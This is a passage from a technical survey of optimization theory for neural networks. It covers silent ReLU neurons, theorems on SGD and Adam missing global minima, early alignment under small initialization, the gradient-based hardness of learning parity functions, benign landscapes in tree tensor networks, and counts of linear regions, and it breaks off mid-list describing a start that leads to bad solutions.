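If a whole layer is silent on all the data, the weights in and below it get no gradient, and the network can learn only a constant. The paper puts the chance that a 10-layer network starts out collapsed in this way at 1% for width 10, more than 10% for width 5, and more than 60% for width 3. Redrawing the weights is an easy remedy. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, without redrawing, the chance of collapse approaches one as depth grows, and that under its own scheme the chance goes to zero with repeated redrawing.

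Widening the network therefore makes it less likely that all its neurons start silent, but more likely that at least one does. In the example with one input between −1 and 1, ten neurons all start silent with probability 4⁻¹⁰, less than one in a million, but at least one starts silent with probability 94%. Jentzen and several co-authors have proved non-convergence theorems based on both events.

### Theorems on missing the best loss

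Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, consider two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained on the population squared-error loss. They assume that the inputs have a continuous density that is positive throughout the inside of a cube, and that the target is continuous but the network cannot represent it exactly. The starting hidden weights and biases must be independent draws from one distribution, up to a scale that may depend on the width, which excludes starts with zero biases.

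Under these assumptions, the probability that training reaches the lowest loss possible at its width tends to zero as the width grows. The result holds for SGD, momentum, Adam and several related methods. The proof has three steps:

1. Each neuron starts silent on the whole cube with some fixed positive probability, so a very wide layer almost surely contains silent neurons.
2. These neurons never move, whichever of the methods does the training and whatever the step sizes.
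3. Any network whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible uses all its neurons, so a network with a silent neuron cannot get there.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* proves a similar result for the training loss and for deep ReLU networks. It assumes that no two training inputs are the same and that the lowest possible training loss is above zero. The probability of reaching the lowest loss is then at most e^(−ρm)/ρ, where m is the width of the first hidden layer and ρ is some positive constant.

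This proof needs three silent neurons in the first layer. With a single hidden layer it is easy to see why three are useful, because together they can produce a narrow spike:

max(0, z + δ) − 2max(0, z) + max(0, z − δ)

Here z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, chosen to be zero at one example and more than δ from zero at the others. The spike changes the output only at that example, so three idle neurons could always lower the loss if their weights could change.

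The constant ρ can be tiny. With ten inputs between −1 and 1 and the starting distribution above, a layer needs more than 200,000 neurons before we can expect three to be silent on the whole range.

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove a weaker result for every fixed architecture. If the activation function is constant on some interval and the average target varies with the input, training has a positive probability of not reaching the lowest population loss. The proof uses the chance that a whole layer starts silent, which limits the network to constant functions. The assumption about the target is necessary, because earlier work shows that SGD reaches the lowest loss with probability one when the target is constant.

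Do and colleagues also prove that the probability of failure tends to one if the depth grows fast enough compared with the width. They derive the condition on depth by counting only layers whose weights and biases all start negative. In a network of width 10, each layer has 110 weights and biases, so the chance that all of them start negative is 2⁻¹¹⁰ per layer, and the guarantee is weak below about 10³³ layers.

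### How much loss is at stake

None of these theorems gives the size of the gap between the loss training reaches and the lowest possible loss. In two-layer networks, silent neurons alone cannot prevent that gap from shrinking to zero as the width grows. If a quarter of the neurons are silent, the others can still match the best network of three quarters the width, whose loss tends to the same limit as that of the best full-width network.

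For example, take the target x² with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. With an even number m of ReLU neurons and an output bias, the best network consists of m + 1 straight pieces of equal length, and its mean squared error is

(2/(m + 1))⁴ / 180

The lowest possible error for 80 neurons is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. If 20 of them start silent, training can do no better than the best 60-neuron network, whose error is 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. The final loss must then be at least three times the optimum, but the difference is negligible next to the target's variance of 0.09. Training may do worse for other reasons. Jentzen and Riekert say that their theorem does not exclude good local minima whose loss approaches the optimum as the width grows, and they cite proofs that this happens in simplified cases, such as networks with one input in which only the biases train.

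The theorems are also consistent with the proofs that wide networks fit their training data. By Zhang and colleagues' construction, a two-layer ReLU network with as many neurons as training examples has weights that give zero training loss, and the theorem about the training loss doesn't cover such networks. That theorem applies to wider and wider two-layer networks only if the training set also grows and always has more examples than the layer has neurons. At the widths in Du and colleagues' proof, many solutions fit the data perfectly, including some that don't use the silent neurons.

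### Neurons turn before they grow

With very small starting weights, neurons turn before they affect one another, as the two student neurons did in the teacher–student setting. The network's output is close to zero at first, so its error on each example is set almost entirely by the target yₖ. With half the mean squared error as the loss, each neuron follows

dw/dt = uD(w),  du/dt = w·D(w)

where D(w) is the sum of yₖxₖ over the examples on which the neuron is active, divided by N. The ratio v = w/u, which gives the neuron's direction, obeys

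dv/dt = D(w) − (v·D(w))v

This equation does not depend on the scale λ of the starting weights, so the neurons turn equally fast however small they are. Neurons that start smaller take longer to grow to a useful size, and the time is proportional to log(1/λ). If λ is small enough, most of the turning is over before the output is noticeably different from zero.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove this for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks whose output weights have locked signs. They credit Maennel and colleagues with first describing the effect in 2018, without a rigorous proof. Neurons with positive output weights move towards directions where w·D(w) is highest for a given length of w, and those with negative output weights move towards directions where it is lowest. In these directions w is parallel to D(w), and Boursier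 and Flammarion call the vectors D(w) extremal. Some ReLU neurons instead become silent, meaning they stop responding to any of the data.

D(w) depends only on which examples activate the neuron, so each pattern of active examples has at most one extremal vector. Analyses of particular data sets have usually found only one or two extremal vectors in total. The theorem assumes that the function w·D(w) has no saddle points on the unit sphere, which always holds with two inputs. The required smallness of λ depends on the data but not on the width, so the result holds even with infinitely many neurons.

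Deeper networks behave similarly. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) shows that in deep homogeneous networks, the weights first settle on a direction in which some hidden neurons have almost no weight. Those neurons stay unused until training reaches the next saddle point.

### Three examples that small weights cannot fit

Boursier and Flammarion use early alignment to construct a data set that training from a small start fails to fit at any width. One version has a single input and a bias, with targets 1, 0.1 and 1 at x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9. The targets form a V, and two ReLU neurons can fit them exactly. The best straight-line fit is the constant 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

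When the bias is treated as the weight on a second input equal to 1, a neuron active only at x = 0.9 has D(w) = (0.3, 0.33). If its output weight is positive, its input weight and bias both grow, so it soon becomes active at x = 0 and then at x = −0.9. If the output weight starts at 0.001, the input weight at 0.0006 and the bias at −0.0004, this takes about 4.7 units of time, during which the output weight grows only fivefold. Once the neuron is active everywhere, D(w) is (0, 0.7), so its input-weight component is zero.

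Every neuron with a positive output weight ends up aligned unless it was silent from the start. The neurons with negative output weights shrink because the targets are all positive. The aligned neurons then grow together like a single neuron. If their combined output starts at one millionth, it takes about ten units of time to reach half its final value of 0.7.

Training stops when the network outputs the constant 0.7, where the targets differ from the output by 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a positive output weight and its fold between the examples would grow and lower the loss. The random start contained such neurons, but early alignment has moved all their folds outside the data. Neurons with negative output weights may still have folds between the examples, but growing them would raise the loss, so gradient flow shrinks them.

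Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens at every width if the starting weights are small enough. With three or more neurons, every starting point has a path to a perfect fit along which the loss never increases, but gradient flow does not follow it. If each output weight starts with a magnitude strictly greater than the norm of its neuron's input weight vector, gradient flow ends at a spurious local minimum.

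The initial neurons here can cover every direction, as the mean-field theorems require, but training destroys that coverage. To preserve it, Chizat and Bach assume a differentiable activation function, and Wojtowytsch assumes a smoothly spread input distribution. Neither condition holds for ReLU neurons trained on a finite data set.

### When missing the training optimum gives a better predictor

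In the three-point example, training misses a real pattern. The same failure can be useful when the data are noisy, because a network that fits every training example also fits the noise. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) study noisy data in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, where the targets are a linear function of d inputs plus random noise.

As the number of examples N grows, D(w) approaches its average over the input distribution, with an error of order √(d log N / N) that holds for all directions at once. In this setting, the average has only two extremal directions, which are nearly opposite. Neurons with positive output weights gather around one, and neurons with negative output weights gather around the other.

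Each group then grows into the least-squares fit of its own half of the data, and together they compute a nearly linear function. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens with high probability at any width, once N is at least of order d³ log d. The excess error on new inputs then shrinks like d/N, but the network never reaches the lowest training loss. The proof assumes that the input distribution is symmetric and excludes inputs nearly perpendicular to the target direction, and that the output weights are at least twice as large in norm as the input weights.

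Their experiments drop these last two restrictions. They trained 10,000 neurons with SGD on normally distributed inputs with d = 5.

| | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the training data exactly | Yes | No |
| Neurons closely aligned with the least-squares solution | 31% | 91% |
| Error on new inputs | Well above least squares | Slightly above least squares |

The change came at about 3,000 examples. Networks trained on more examples still had some neurons pointing in other directions, which fitted a few individual examples and barely affected predictions. Results were similar in runs with a more complex target, with the smooth activation function GELU, and with Adam.

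Qiao and colleagues argue instead that, for one input and many examples, the finite step size makes exact fits unstable. But in Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, training failed to fit the data even with arbitrarily small steps, so step size cannot be the whole explanation. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that something similar happens in diffusion models and in language models that learn from examples in their prompt, but the theorem does not cover either.

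### Learning a linear teacher from a small start

Without noise, the linear function fits the data perfectly, so early alignment no longer leads away from the optimum. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (November 2026) prove in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that SGD learns a noiseless linear target at every width of two or more. The target is βθ·x, where θ has length 1, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. SGD uses one example at a time from a fixed training set and trains both layers without a penalty on the weights.

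The inputs x and −x are equally likely, and each contributes the same vector (θ·x)x to the average. Exactly one of the two activates the neuron, so the average over active inputs is θ/2, whatever the neuron's own direction. Every neuron with a positive output weight is therefore pulled towards θ, and every neuron with a negative one towards −θ. Let A be the size of the output weight and B the length of the part of w that points towards the neuron's own target direction, negative if it points away. Early in training

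dA/dt = βB/2,  dB/dt = βA/2

in suitable units of time. The sum A + B grows exponentially and the difference A − B dies away, while the part of w at right angles to θ hardly changes. The neurons therefore align. In the second phase each group grows until its total strength is about β, and the proof shows that this growth does not undo the alignment.

The sum A + B at the start also determines each neuron's share of its group's output, which is proportional to the square of that sum. For example, if a group has two neurons whose input and output weights all start at the same size, and one points in its target direction while the other is at right angles to it, they end up with 80% and 20% of the output. In 60 runs with 20 inputs and widths of 4, 16 and 64, the correlation between predicted and observed shares on a logarithmic scale was at least 0.948 at each width.

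Minimizing the loss does not by itself guarantee this alignment. At width four or more, infinitely many perfect fits have neurons that are not aligned with θ, and SGD would stay at any of them if it started there. In this setting, the theorem covers all four claims for the population loss, from existence to feasible time. Reaching an error of order βε takes about d/ε² examples and d²/ε³ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

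At the start, the product of each neuron's input and output weight sizes must be of order βε⁴/√m, the two sizes must be within 25% of each other, and each sign must have at least a quarter of the neurons. No neuron may point too far from its target direction. With enough inputs and neurons, a random start that doesn't depend on θ meets these conditions with high probability. Tsikouras and colleagues prove only that the network is accurate at a particular stopping time. They leave open the cases of larger starting weights and richer targets.

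### What decides between success and failure

Small initial weights leave the network with a few groups of neurons, and success depends on whether those groups can represent the target. A linear function needs one group with positive output weights and one with negative, and alignment provides both. The V-shaped data need two groups with positive output weights, but alignment leaves only one. When the N training examples are mutually orthogonal, which requires at least N input dimensions, there are about 2ᴺ extremal vectors, so the neurons of a wide network can keep many different directions.

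With large starting weights, in the kernel regime, the neurons' folds stay spread among the examples, so very wide networks fit the data. But the network learns no new features, which can hurt its predictions. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise, but that case is even harder to analyse.

They also tested what else can preserve the spread of directions. If the output signs are not locked, some output weights change sign during alignment, and the network fits the three examples. This does not always work, because on another data set that needs eight neurons, a network with unlocked signs ended up equivalent to one with five. A leaky ReLU keeps some neurons moving slowly, so a wide enough network with a fixed starting scale fits the three examples. But at any given width, the network fails if the starting scale is small enough.

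Small changes to the data can also alter the outcome when training fits every example. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. If the data set contains −x with the opposite label for every x, gradient flow from a small start finds the linear classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. But adding three suitable examples to any separable data set can make gradient flow end at a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could achieve.

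## Functions that cannot be learned in feasible time

A different start or a wider layer often removes the obstacles caused by silent neurons, locked signs and early alignment. Parity functions are instead hard to learn because the gradient hardly depends on which parity function is the target.

A parity function of a d-bit string depends only on a subset of the bits. It equals 1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd. The learner receives random strings with their labels but not the subset. With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about 1.07 billion.

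### A small network that computes parity

Let c be the number of ones in the subset. A ReLU neuron with input weight 1 on the subset's bits and 0 on the others computes max(0, c + b), where b is its bias. Three such neurons, with biases ½ − 2i, −2i and −2i − ½ and output weights 1, −2 and 1, form a narrow spike like the one in the theorem on silent neurons. The spike is ½ when c = 2i and 0 at every other whole number. For 30 bits, 15 spikes cover the even counts from 2 to 30, and one more neuron, max(0, ½ − c), covers zero. Multiplying the sum of the spikes and this last neuron by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the parity, so 46 neurons are enough for any subset. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) uses this kind of construction to show that slightly more than 3d/2 neurons can represent every parity of d bits.

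They then trained ReLU networks with 10d neurons, more than six times that width, on randomly chosen parities. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits, accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits belong to the subset. Thirty independent equations determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves them almost instantly, so the difficulty comes from learning by gradients rather than from a lack of information in the examples.

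### Why the gradient barely depends on the subset

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. A guess that gets the subset right except for one bit is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, so a learner that measures only accuracy cannot distinguish it from any other wrong guess.

The same fact limits the gradient. With squared error, the gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x))g(x), where p is the network's output, h is the target parity and g(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Only the average of h(x)g(x) depends on the target. For a single weight, this is the correlation between one function, gⱼ, and the parity h. Because the parities are mutually orthogonal, Pythagoras's theorem applies: the squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most the average of gⱼ². The mean over the candidates is therefore smaller by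 a factor of 2ᵈ. Summing over the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

Var ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

Here Var is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a random parity and the average gradient over all parities, and G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of g(x). The bound on Var holds at every weight setting and for every differentiable model, however wide, although G can grow with the width. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove the bound for a class of classification losses.

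For 30 bits, the typical distance is at most G/√2³⁰, or G/32,768. This is the signal SGD has to detect despite sampling noise. If the network's output is close to zero, the noise in the gradient from a batch of 1,000 examples is about G/32, roughly a thousand times the signal. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples per batch, as many as there are subsets.

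*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that this bound alone doesn't prove SGD fails, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. A proof has to limit how accurately the learner sees each gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if each gradient has a small arbitrary error, the number of steps must grow exponentially with d.

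All of this assumes a randomly chosen subset, but a user may care about a particular one. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, explain why the same limits apply when training starts from random weights. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, no input bit is special, so training does equally well on average for all subsets of the same size. If training typically fails on a random subset, it therefore typically fails on any particular subset of that size.

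### Statistical queries

A statistical-query learner proposes a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within a tolerance τ. It never sees an individual example. Each entry of a gradient is also an average over the data distribution, so T steps of gradient descent on p weights amount to Tp queries.

Kearns proved that no such learner can learn parities using polynomially many queries and a tolerance that shrinks no faster than polynomially in d. By the Pythagoras argument, any query's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can shift the average by more than τ. For all the others, the learner may receive the same uninformative answer. With a tolerance of 0.01, one query rules out at most 10,000 subsets. Working through the billion subsets of 30 bits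 takes about 100,000 queries, which is feasible, but for 100 bits it takes about 10²⁶. A network with a million weights makes a million queries per step and would still need about 10²⁰ steps. A wider network makes more queries per step, but a network of polynomial size makes only polynomially many.

### When SGD can do more

SGD isn't quite a statistical-query learner, because it averages gradients over actual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows when this difference matters. In the paper's model, SGD draws b new examples at each step, clips every gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1, and rounds it to a multiple of the precision ρ.

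Suppose SGD trains a network with p weights for T steps, using batches of size b and gradients rounded to precision ρ. If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), a statistical-query learner with Tp queries and tolerance ρ/8 can match SGD up to an extra error δ. SGD with coarse gradients and large batches therefore can't learn parities efficiently from any start. If bρ is below 1/8, then for every algorithm that learns from examples, there is a network and a distribution of starting weights from which SGD does as well, up to an error δ. If the algorithm uses m examples of n bits each, SGD needs on the order of mn/δ steps.

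With a precision of 0.001, the simulation works for batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the limit to statistical queries applies to batches of at least some multiple of a million. Abbe and colleagues do not settle what happens for batch sizes in between.

The simulation uses two tricks. The first stores the answer to a query in the weights. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the model is 1 − Φ(x)·w, with w starting at zero. The model initially outputs 1 on every input, so only examples with label 0 produce an error, and one step of size 1 sets w to the average of Φ(x) over the batch, with label-1 examples counted as zero. The second trick extracts a single example from such averages. If Φ only takes the values 0 and 1, its average over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so a sufficiently precise answer determines it exactly. The learner can then count how many examples in a batch begin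 with a given string of bits, and lengthen the string bit by bit until only one example matches. Once the weights contain enough examples, the rest of the network runs the simulated algorithm on them, which for parities can be Gaussian elimination.

The network's starting weights must therefore encode the whole algorithm as a circuit, including a clock that tracks which query comes next. The activation function has five linear pieces, and the middle one is flat so that rounding errors don't gradually change the weights that should stay fixed. With ReLU neurons, the construction needs some weights to be frozen. The starting weights don't depend on the unknown subset that defines the parity, but Abbe and colleagues stress that nothing in current practice looks like them.

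Abbe and Sandon had already proved the result for batches of a single example, even with some noise in the gradients. They also proved that noisy gradient descent with the full gradient can't learn parities, whatever its starting point. But Abbe and colleagues show that gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples can also simulate any learner that uses m examples, provided ρ is below 1/(8m), so randomness in the choice of examples isn't essential.

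None of this shows what SGD does with precise gradients from an ordinary random start. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that it fails whenever the average squared correlation between the target and the function a random network computes shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial. They expect the randomness of the start to have the same effect as noise in the gradients.

### What ordinary networks do on sparse parities

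If the subset is known to contain only k of the n bits, there are far fewer candidates, for example 27,405 when n = 30 and k = 4. Statistical-query learners still need on the order of nᵏ queries, which is feasible when k is small.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of small network from standard random starts on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. The networks included ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, and batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, with at least one step size, at least a fifth of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, although the exponent increased at larger n.

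The loss typically stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues rule out random search as the explanation. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of their million runs on one such task did. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times to learn the task, whichever examples SGD drew.

From the beginning, the gradient contains a small signal about which bits belong to the subset. If bits are written as 1 and −1, a parity is the product of its bits. For a ReLU neuron whose input weights are all 1, the gradient for bit i is, up to sign, the average of the target times xᵢ over the strings on which the neuron is active. If bit i belongs to the subset, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most bits are 1, and this majority pattern correlates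 more strongly with products of fewer bits.

For a two-bit parity among 31 bits, the gradient entries have size 0.072 for the two relevant bits and 0.0025 for the others. A batch of 1,000 examples has noise of about 0.02 per entry, so the relevant bits stand out. For a four-bit parity, the entries have size 0.0025 for the relevant bits and 0.0003 for the others, and it takes a batch of around 100,000 examples to shrink the noise to the size of the gap between them. With smaller batches, the signal has to accumulate over many steps.

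Barak and colleagues prove that SGD turns this signal into a full solution for two-layer ReLU networks when k is even. The result requires a width of at least order 2ᵏk log(k/ε), which doesn't depend on n, where ε is the final loss. The proof also requires a special initialization with weights of 1 and −1, and batches of order nᵏ log(n/ε), much larger than those that worked in the experiments. At widths this small, no fixed kernel can fit all sparse parities, so the hidden weights have to learn the relevant bits.

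The long plateau can be explained with a model that multiplies k linear functions, each of which sees its own group of n/k bits, including one relevant bit. If all weights start at 1, the gradient of the average product of output and target is zero for the irrelevant weights, while every relevant weight follows dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹. For n = 400 and k = 4, this gives w = 1/√(1 − 2t). Each group also has 99 irrelevant weights, whose contributions typically add up to about 10 in size. The relevant weight reaches 10 at t = 0.495, which is 99% of the time the model takes to get every string right, but the model still misclassifies about 39% of strings at that point. The relevant weights therefore grow throughout the plateau while the error stays high.

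Extra width speeds up learning only up to a point. When the task was to compute the parity of three bits out of 40, the time needed to learn it stopped improving once the network was large, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with each additional neuron.

### Targets with a staircase

A target that combines a hard parity with simpler ones can be far easier to learn than the hard parity alone. A staircase function adds one bit at a time:

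y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

Suppose y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₅, where the 15 bits are chosen from 30 in an unknown order. A statistical-query learner can test the 30 single bits to find x₁, then the 29 products of x₁ with another bit to find x₂, and so on. This takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 16 = 345 queries, with a tolerance of 0.03 once y is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The last term alone is a parity over one of 155 million possible subsets of 15 bits.

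Gradient descent benefits in the same way, as a model with four weights shows:

f = w₁x₁ + w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₁w₂w₃x₁x₂x₃ + w₁w₂w₃w₄x₁x₂x₃x₄

Suppose every weight starts at 0.1 and gradient steps of size 0.01 increase the average of f times the target. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, every gradient entry starts at 0.001, and the weights take about 5,000 steps to reach 1. If the target is the four-term staircase, the gradient for w₁ starts at 1.1. Each weight increases the gradient for the next as it grows, and all four pass 1 after about 130 steps.

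Abbe and colleagues report the converse, that under certain regularity conditions on the architecture and the random start, gradient methods can learn only functions with this kind of hierarchical structure.

### A model with no bad valleys and hard targets

The landscape theorems show that a wide enough ReLU network has no spurious valleys for any target, including parities. But for the population loss on 30 bits, this guarantee requires 2³⁰ neurons, one for each possible string, so hard targets may still create bad valleys in networks of practical size.

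Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, show that this need not be the reason. They study tree tensor networks, which replace the neurons by a tree of small tensors. Each node receives a vector from every branch below it and passes one vector up. A node with two inputs a and b computes

cₖ = Σ Wᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ

and training adjusts the entries of W. The output is linear in each input separately but not in both together. If every node has only one input, the tree becomes a chain of matrices, a standard toy model called a deep linear network, which can compute only linear functions.

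A tree tensor network can compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable at most once. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the bits 0 and 1, a node computes the exclusive or of two bits when its entry Wᵢⱼₖ is 1 for k equal to the parity of i and j, and 0 otherwise. A tree of such nodes computes the parity of all the inputs. Replacing some of them with nodes that pass on one input and ignore the other gives the parity of a subset. A network of n − 1 nodes with two-entry vectors can therefore represent every parity of n bits, so Kearns's theorem applies to it as it does to ReLU networks.

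Furman and colleagues prove that the loss landscape is nevertheless benign for every target the network can represent. In their main theorem, every local minimum of the population squared error at which the weights have minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. Weights have minimum norm when no other weights that compute the same function have a smaller sum of squares.

The proof looks at what happens when training is stuck at a positive loss. At such a point, some of the vectors passed between nodes use fewer dimensions than they have. Take a connected group of N nodes joined by these partly used links, and change all of them together by an amount of size t in the unused dimensions. The output changes by tᴺU, where the proof chooses the tensor U so that it reduces the error R. In the simplest case the loss changes by

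tᴺ⟨R, U⟩ + ½t²ᴺ‖U‖²

up to a constant factor. The first term is negative and dominates when t is small, so the point is not a local minimum. The decrease requires all N nodes to move at once.

Minimum norm is equivalent to a balance between the weights at the two ends of every link. Gradient flow conserves any imbalance, just as it conserves the difference between squared input and output weights in a ReLU neuron, so training that starts at minimum norm stays there. An ordinary random start is not exactly balanced, but a weight penalty shrinks the imbalance exponentially, as it does in ReLU networks.

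Without the condition, spurious local minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one in a small tree. Even then, every point with positive loss has a path to strictly lower loss along which the loss never increases. The path first moves at constant loss, through weights that compute the same function, to a point of minimum norm, and then descends as in the theorem. There are also no spurious valleys. Minimum-norm weights stay bounded as long as the function does, so every connected piece of a sublevel set has a lowest point. The loss there must be zero, because otherwise the path would lead lower within the same piece.

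The theorem's other assumptions are also necessary. Furman and colleagues cite or construct counterexamples for targets the network can't represent, for other losses and for networks with loops. They checked the main theorem in Lean, along with a companion theorem that any point with zero gradient and positive loss leaves some dimensions unused. The result on escape paths has a conventional proof that they did not check in Lean.

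### The saddle in front of parity

With valleys ruled out, Furman and colleagues propose that very flat saddle points make some targets hard to learn. They analyse the parity of all n bits, where n is a power of two, computed by a balanced tree whose n/2 bottom nodes each read two bits. At the point θ₀, every tensor entry is ½, so the network gives both answers the value ½ for every input.

To lower the loss, the output has to begin to follow the parity. A bottom node whose entries are all ½ gives the same output whichever bits it reads, and parity is balanced as soon as one bit is unknown. So if even one bottom node keeps its original weights, the output has no correlation with the target. The same is true if the top node stays as it was. A decrease in the loss therefore requires at least n/2 + 1 nodes to change together, and the effects of these changes multiply. If r is the distance from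 θ₀, the loss can't fall by more than

C·rⁿᐟ²⁺¹

for some constant C, as long as r is small enough. In other words, θ₀ is a saddle point of order at least n/2. Furman and colleagues conjecture from numerical checks at n = 4 and n = 8 that the true order is n − 2.

For n = 32 the exponent is 17, so the loss can fall by at most C × 10⁻¹⁷ at a distance of r = 0.1 from the saddle and by at most C × 10⁻³⁴ at r = 0.01. The theorem does not specify C or the range of r, but adding up the terms in the proof for n = 32 shows that the bound holds at r = 0.1 with C below 10⁻¹³. The loss at the saddle is 0.125, and moving 0.1 away can therefore lower it by no more than 10⁻³⁰. The solution with an exclusive or at every node is about 7.9 from the saddle.

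Flatness of this kind can make escape extremely slow. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls like −s² with displacement s along the escape direction. Gradient flow increases s exponentially, so the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the starting displacement s₀. If the loss falls like −cs¹⁷, the escape time is about 1/(255c·s₀¹⁵), or 4 × 10¹²/c when s₀ = 0.1. Furman and colleagues point out that the order of the saddle rises with the number of nodes that must change in one coordinated move, and that earlier work by Abbe and others found a similar pattern in neural networks. A staircase target avoids the problem because each part of the move lowers the loss on its own.

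Connectivity does not imply feasible learning. In tree tensor networks of modest size, for every parity function, every starting point has a path to a solution along which the loss never increases, but no method limited to statistical queries can learn all parities in polynomial time. The same hardness holds for ReLU networks, because a width slightly above 3d/2 is enough to represent every parity, but this does not show that they have no spurious valleys at that width.

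The saddle explanation is less certain than either theorem. Furman and colleagues prove that the saddle exists, but only for tree tensor networks and the parity of all the bits, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset. They do not prove that training from a random start comes close to the saddle, and they only sketch how the saddle would slow SGD.

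## Which of the available solutions training finds

When training fits the data, it ends at one of many functions that fit equally well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, then recorded its predictions for 100 other images. Each prediction could go either way, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets of predictions are consistent with a perfect training score. The network can represent all of them, but a single run produces only one. Whether training can reach a particular function is therefore a question of how likely a run from a random start is to end there, and these probabilities are extremely uneven.

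### Fewer linear pieces than the network could have

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. A layer can fold its input back on itself, so each fold in the next layer appears several times in the final function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that needs only 3n + 4 neurons. With n = 20, 64 neurons produce more than a million teeth. But adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of this structure.

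At a random start, the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is provably proportional to the number of neurons times the segment's length, however the layers are arranged. A neuron creates a fold, where one piece meets the next, wherever its weighted sum plus bias crosses zero. If the sum has a moderate slope, it can cross zero many times in a short distance only by going up and down within a narrow range. A random bias is unlikely to put zero inside that range, so each neuron adds only a few folds per unit of length on average.

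*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the count to inputs with more dimensions. An activation region is a set of inputs that switch on exactly the same neurons. The network is linear on each region, so there are at least as many regions as linear pieces. For a network with n neurons and d inputs, where n is at least d, the average number of regions in a large enough cube of volume V is at most

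V · (Tn)ᵈ / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' sums vary and how tightly the biases cluster. In wide networks with the usual random start, T stays bounded, and the depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem also applies to trained weights, but T is not guaranteed to stay small during training. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2ⁿ, which is no restriction. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines and planes through the input space instead.

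Along lines through the input space, their networks started with about one region per neuron. The number dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 passes through the data. They then tried to increase the number of regions by training a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. This network started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorising more points increased the number slightly, and no learning rate raised it by more than a small factor. With the largest number of points, training failed.

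A single layer of 96 neurons cuts the plane into at most 4,657 regions, so the extra depth added nothing at the start. With some weights, though, the three-layer network has far more regions. Each of the first two layers can fold a square into 16 parts in each direction, so together they produce 16⁴ = 65,536 overlapping pieces. The 32 neurons of the last layer can cut each piece into 529 regions, about 35 million in total.

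The number of regions is only one measure of complexity, and it still grows quickly with width. These results mainly concern the additional regions that depth makes possible, which require finely coordinated weights. A random draw almost never provides such weights, and training did not produce them in these tests.

### A start that leads to bad solutions

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed the start and kept the rest of the training the same. They prepared the starting weights from the training images without using the correct labels:

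1. Make several copies of each training image and set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero.
2. Give every copy a label chosen at random.
3. Train the network from an ordinary random start until it fits these labels.

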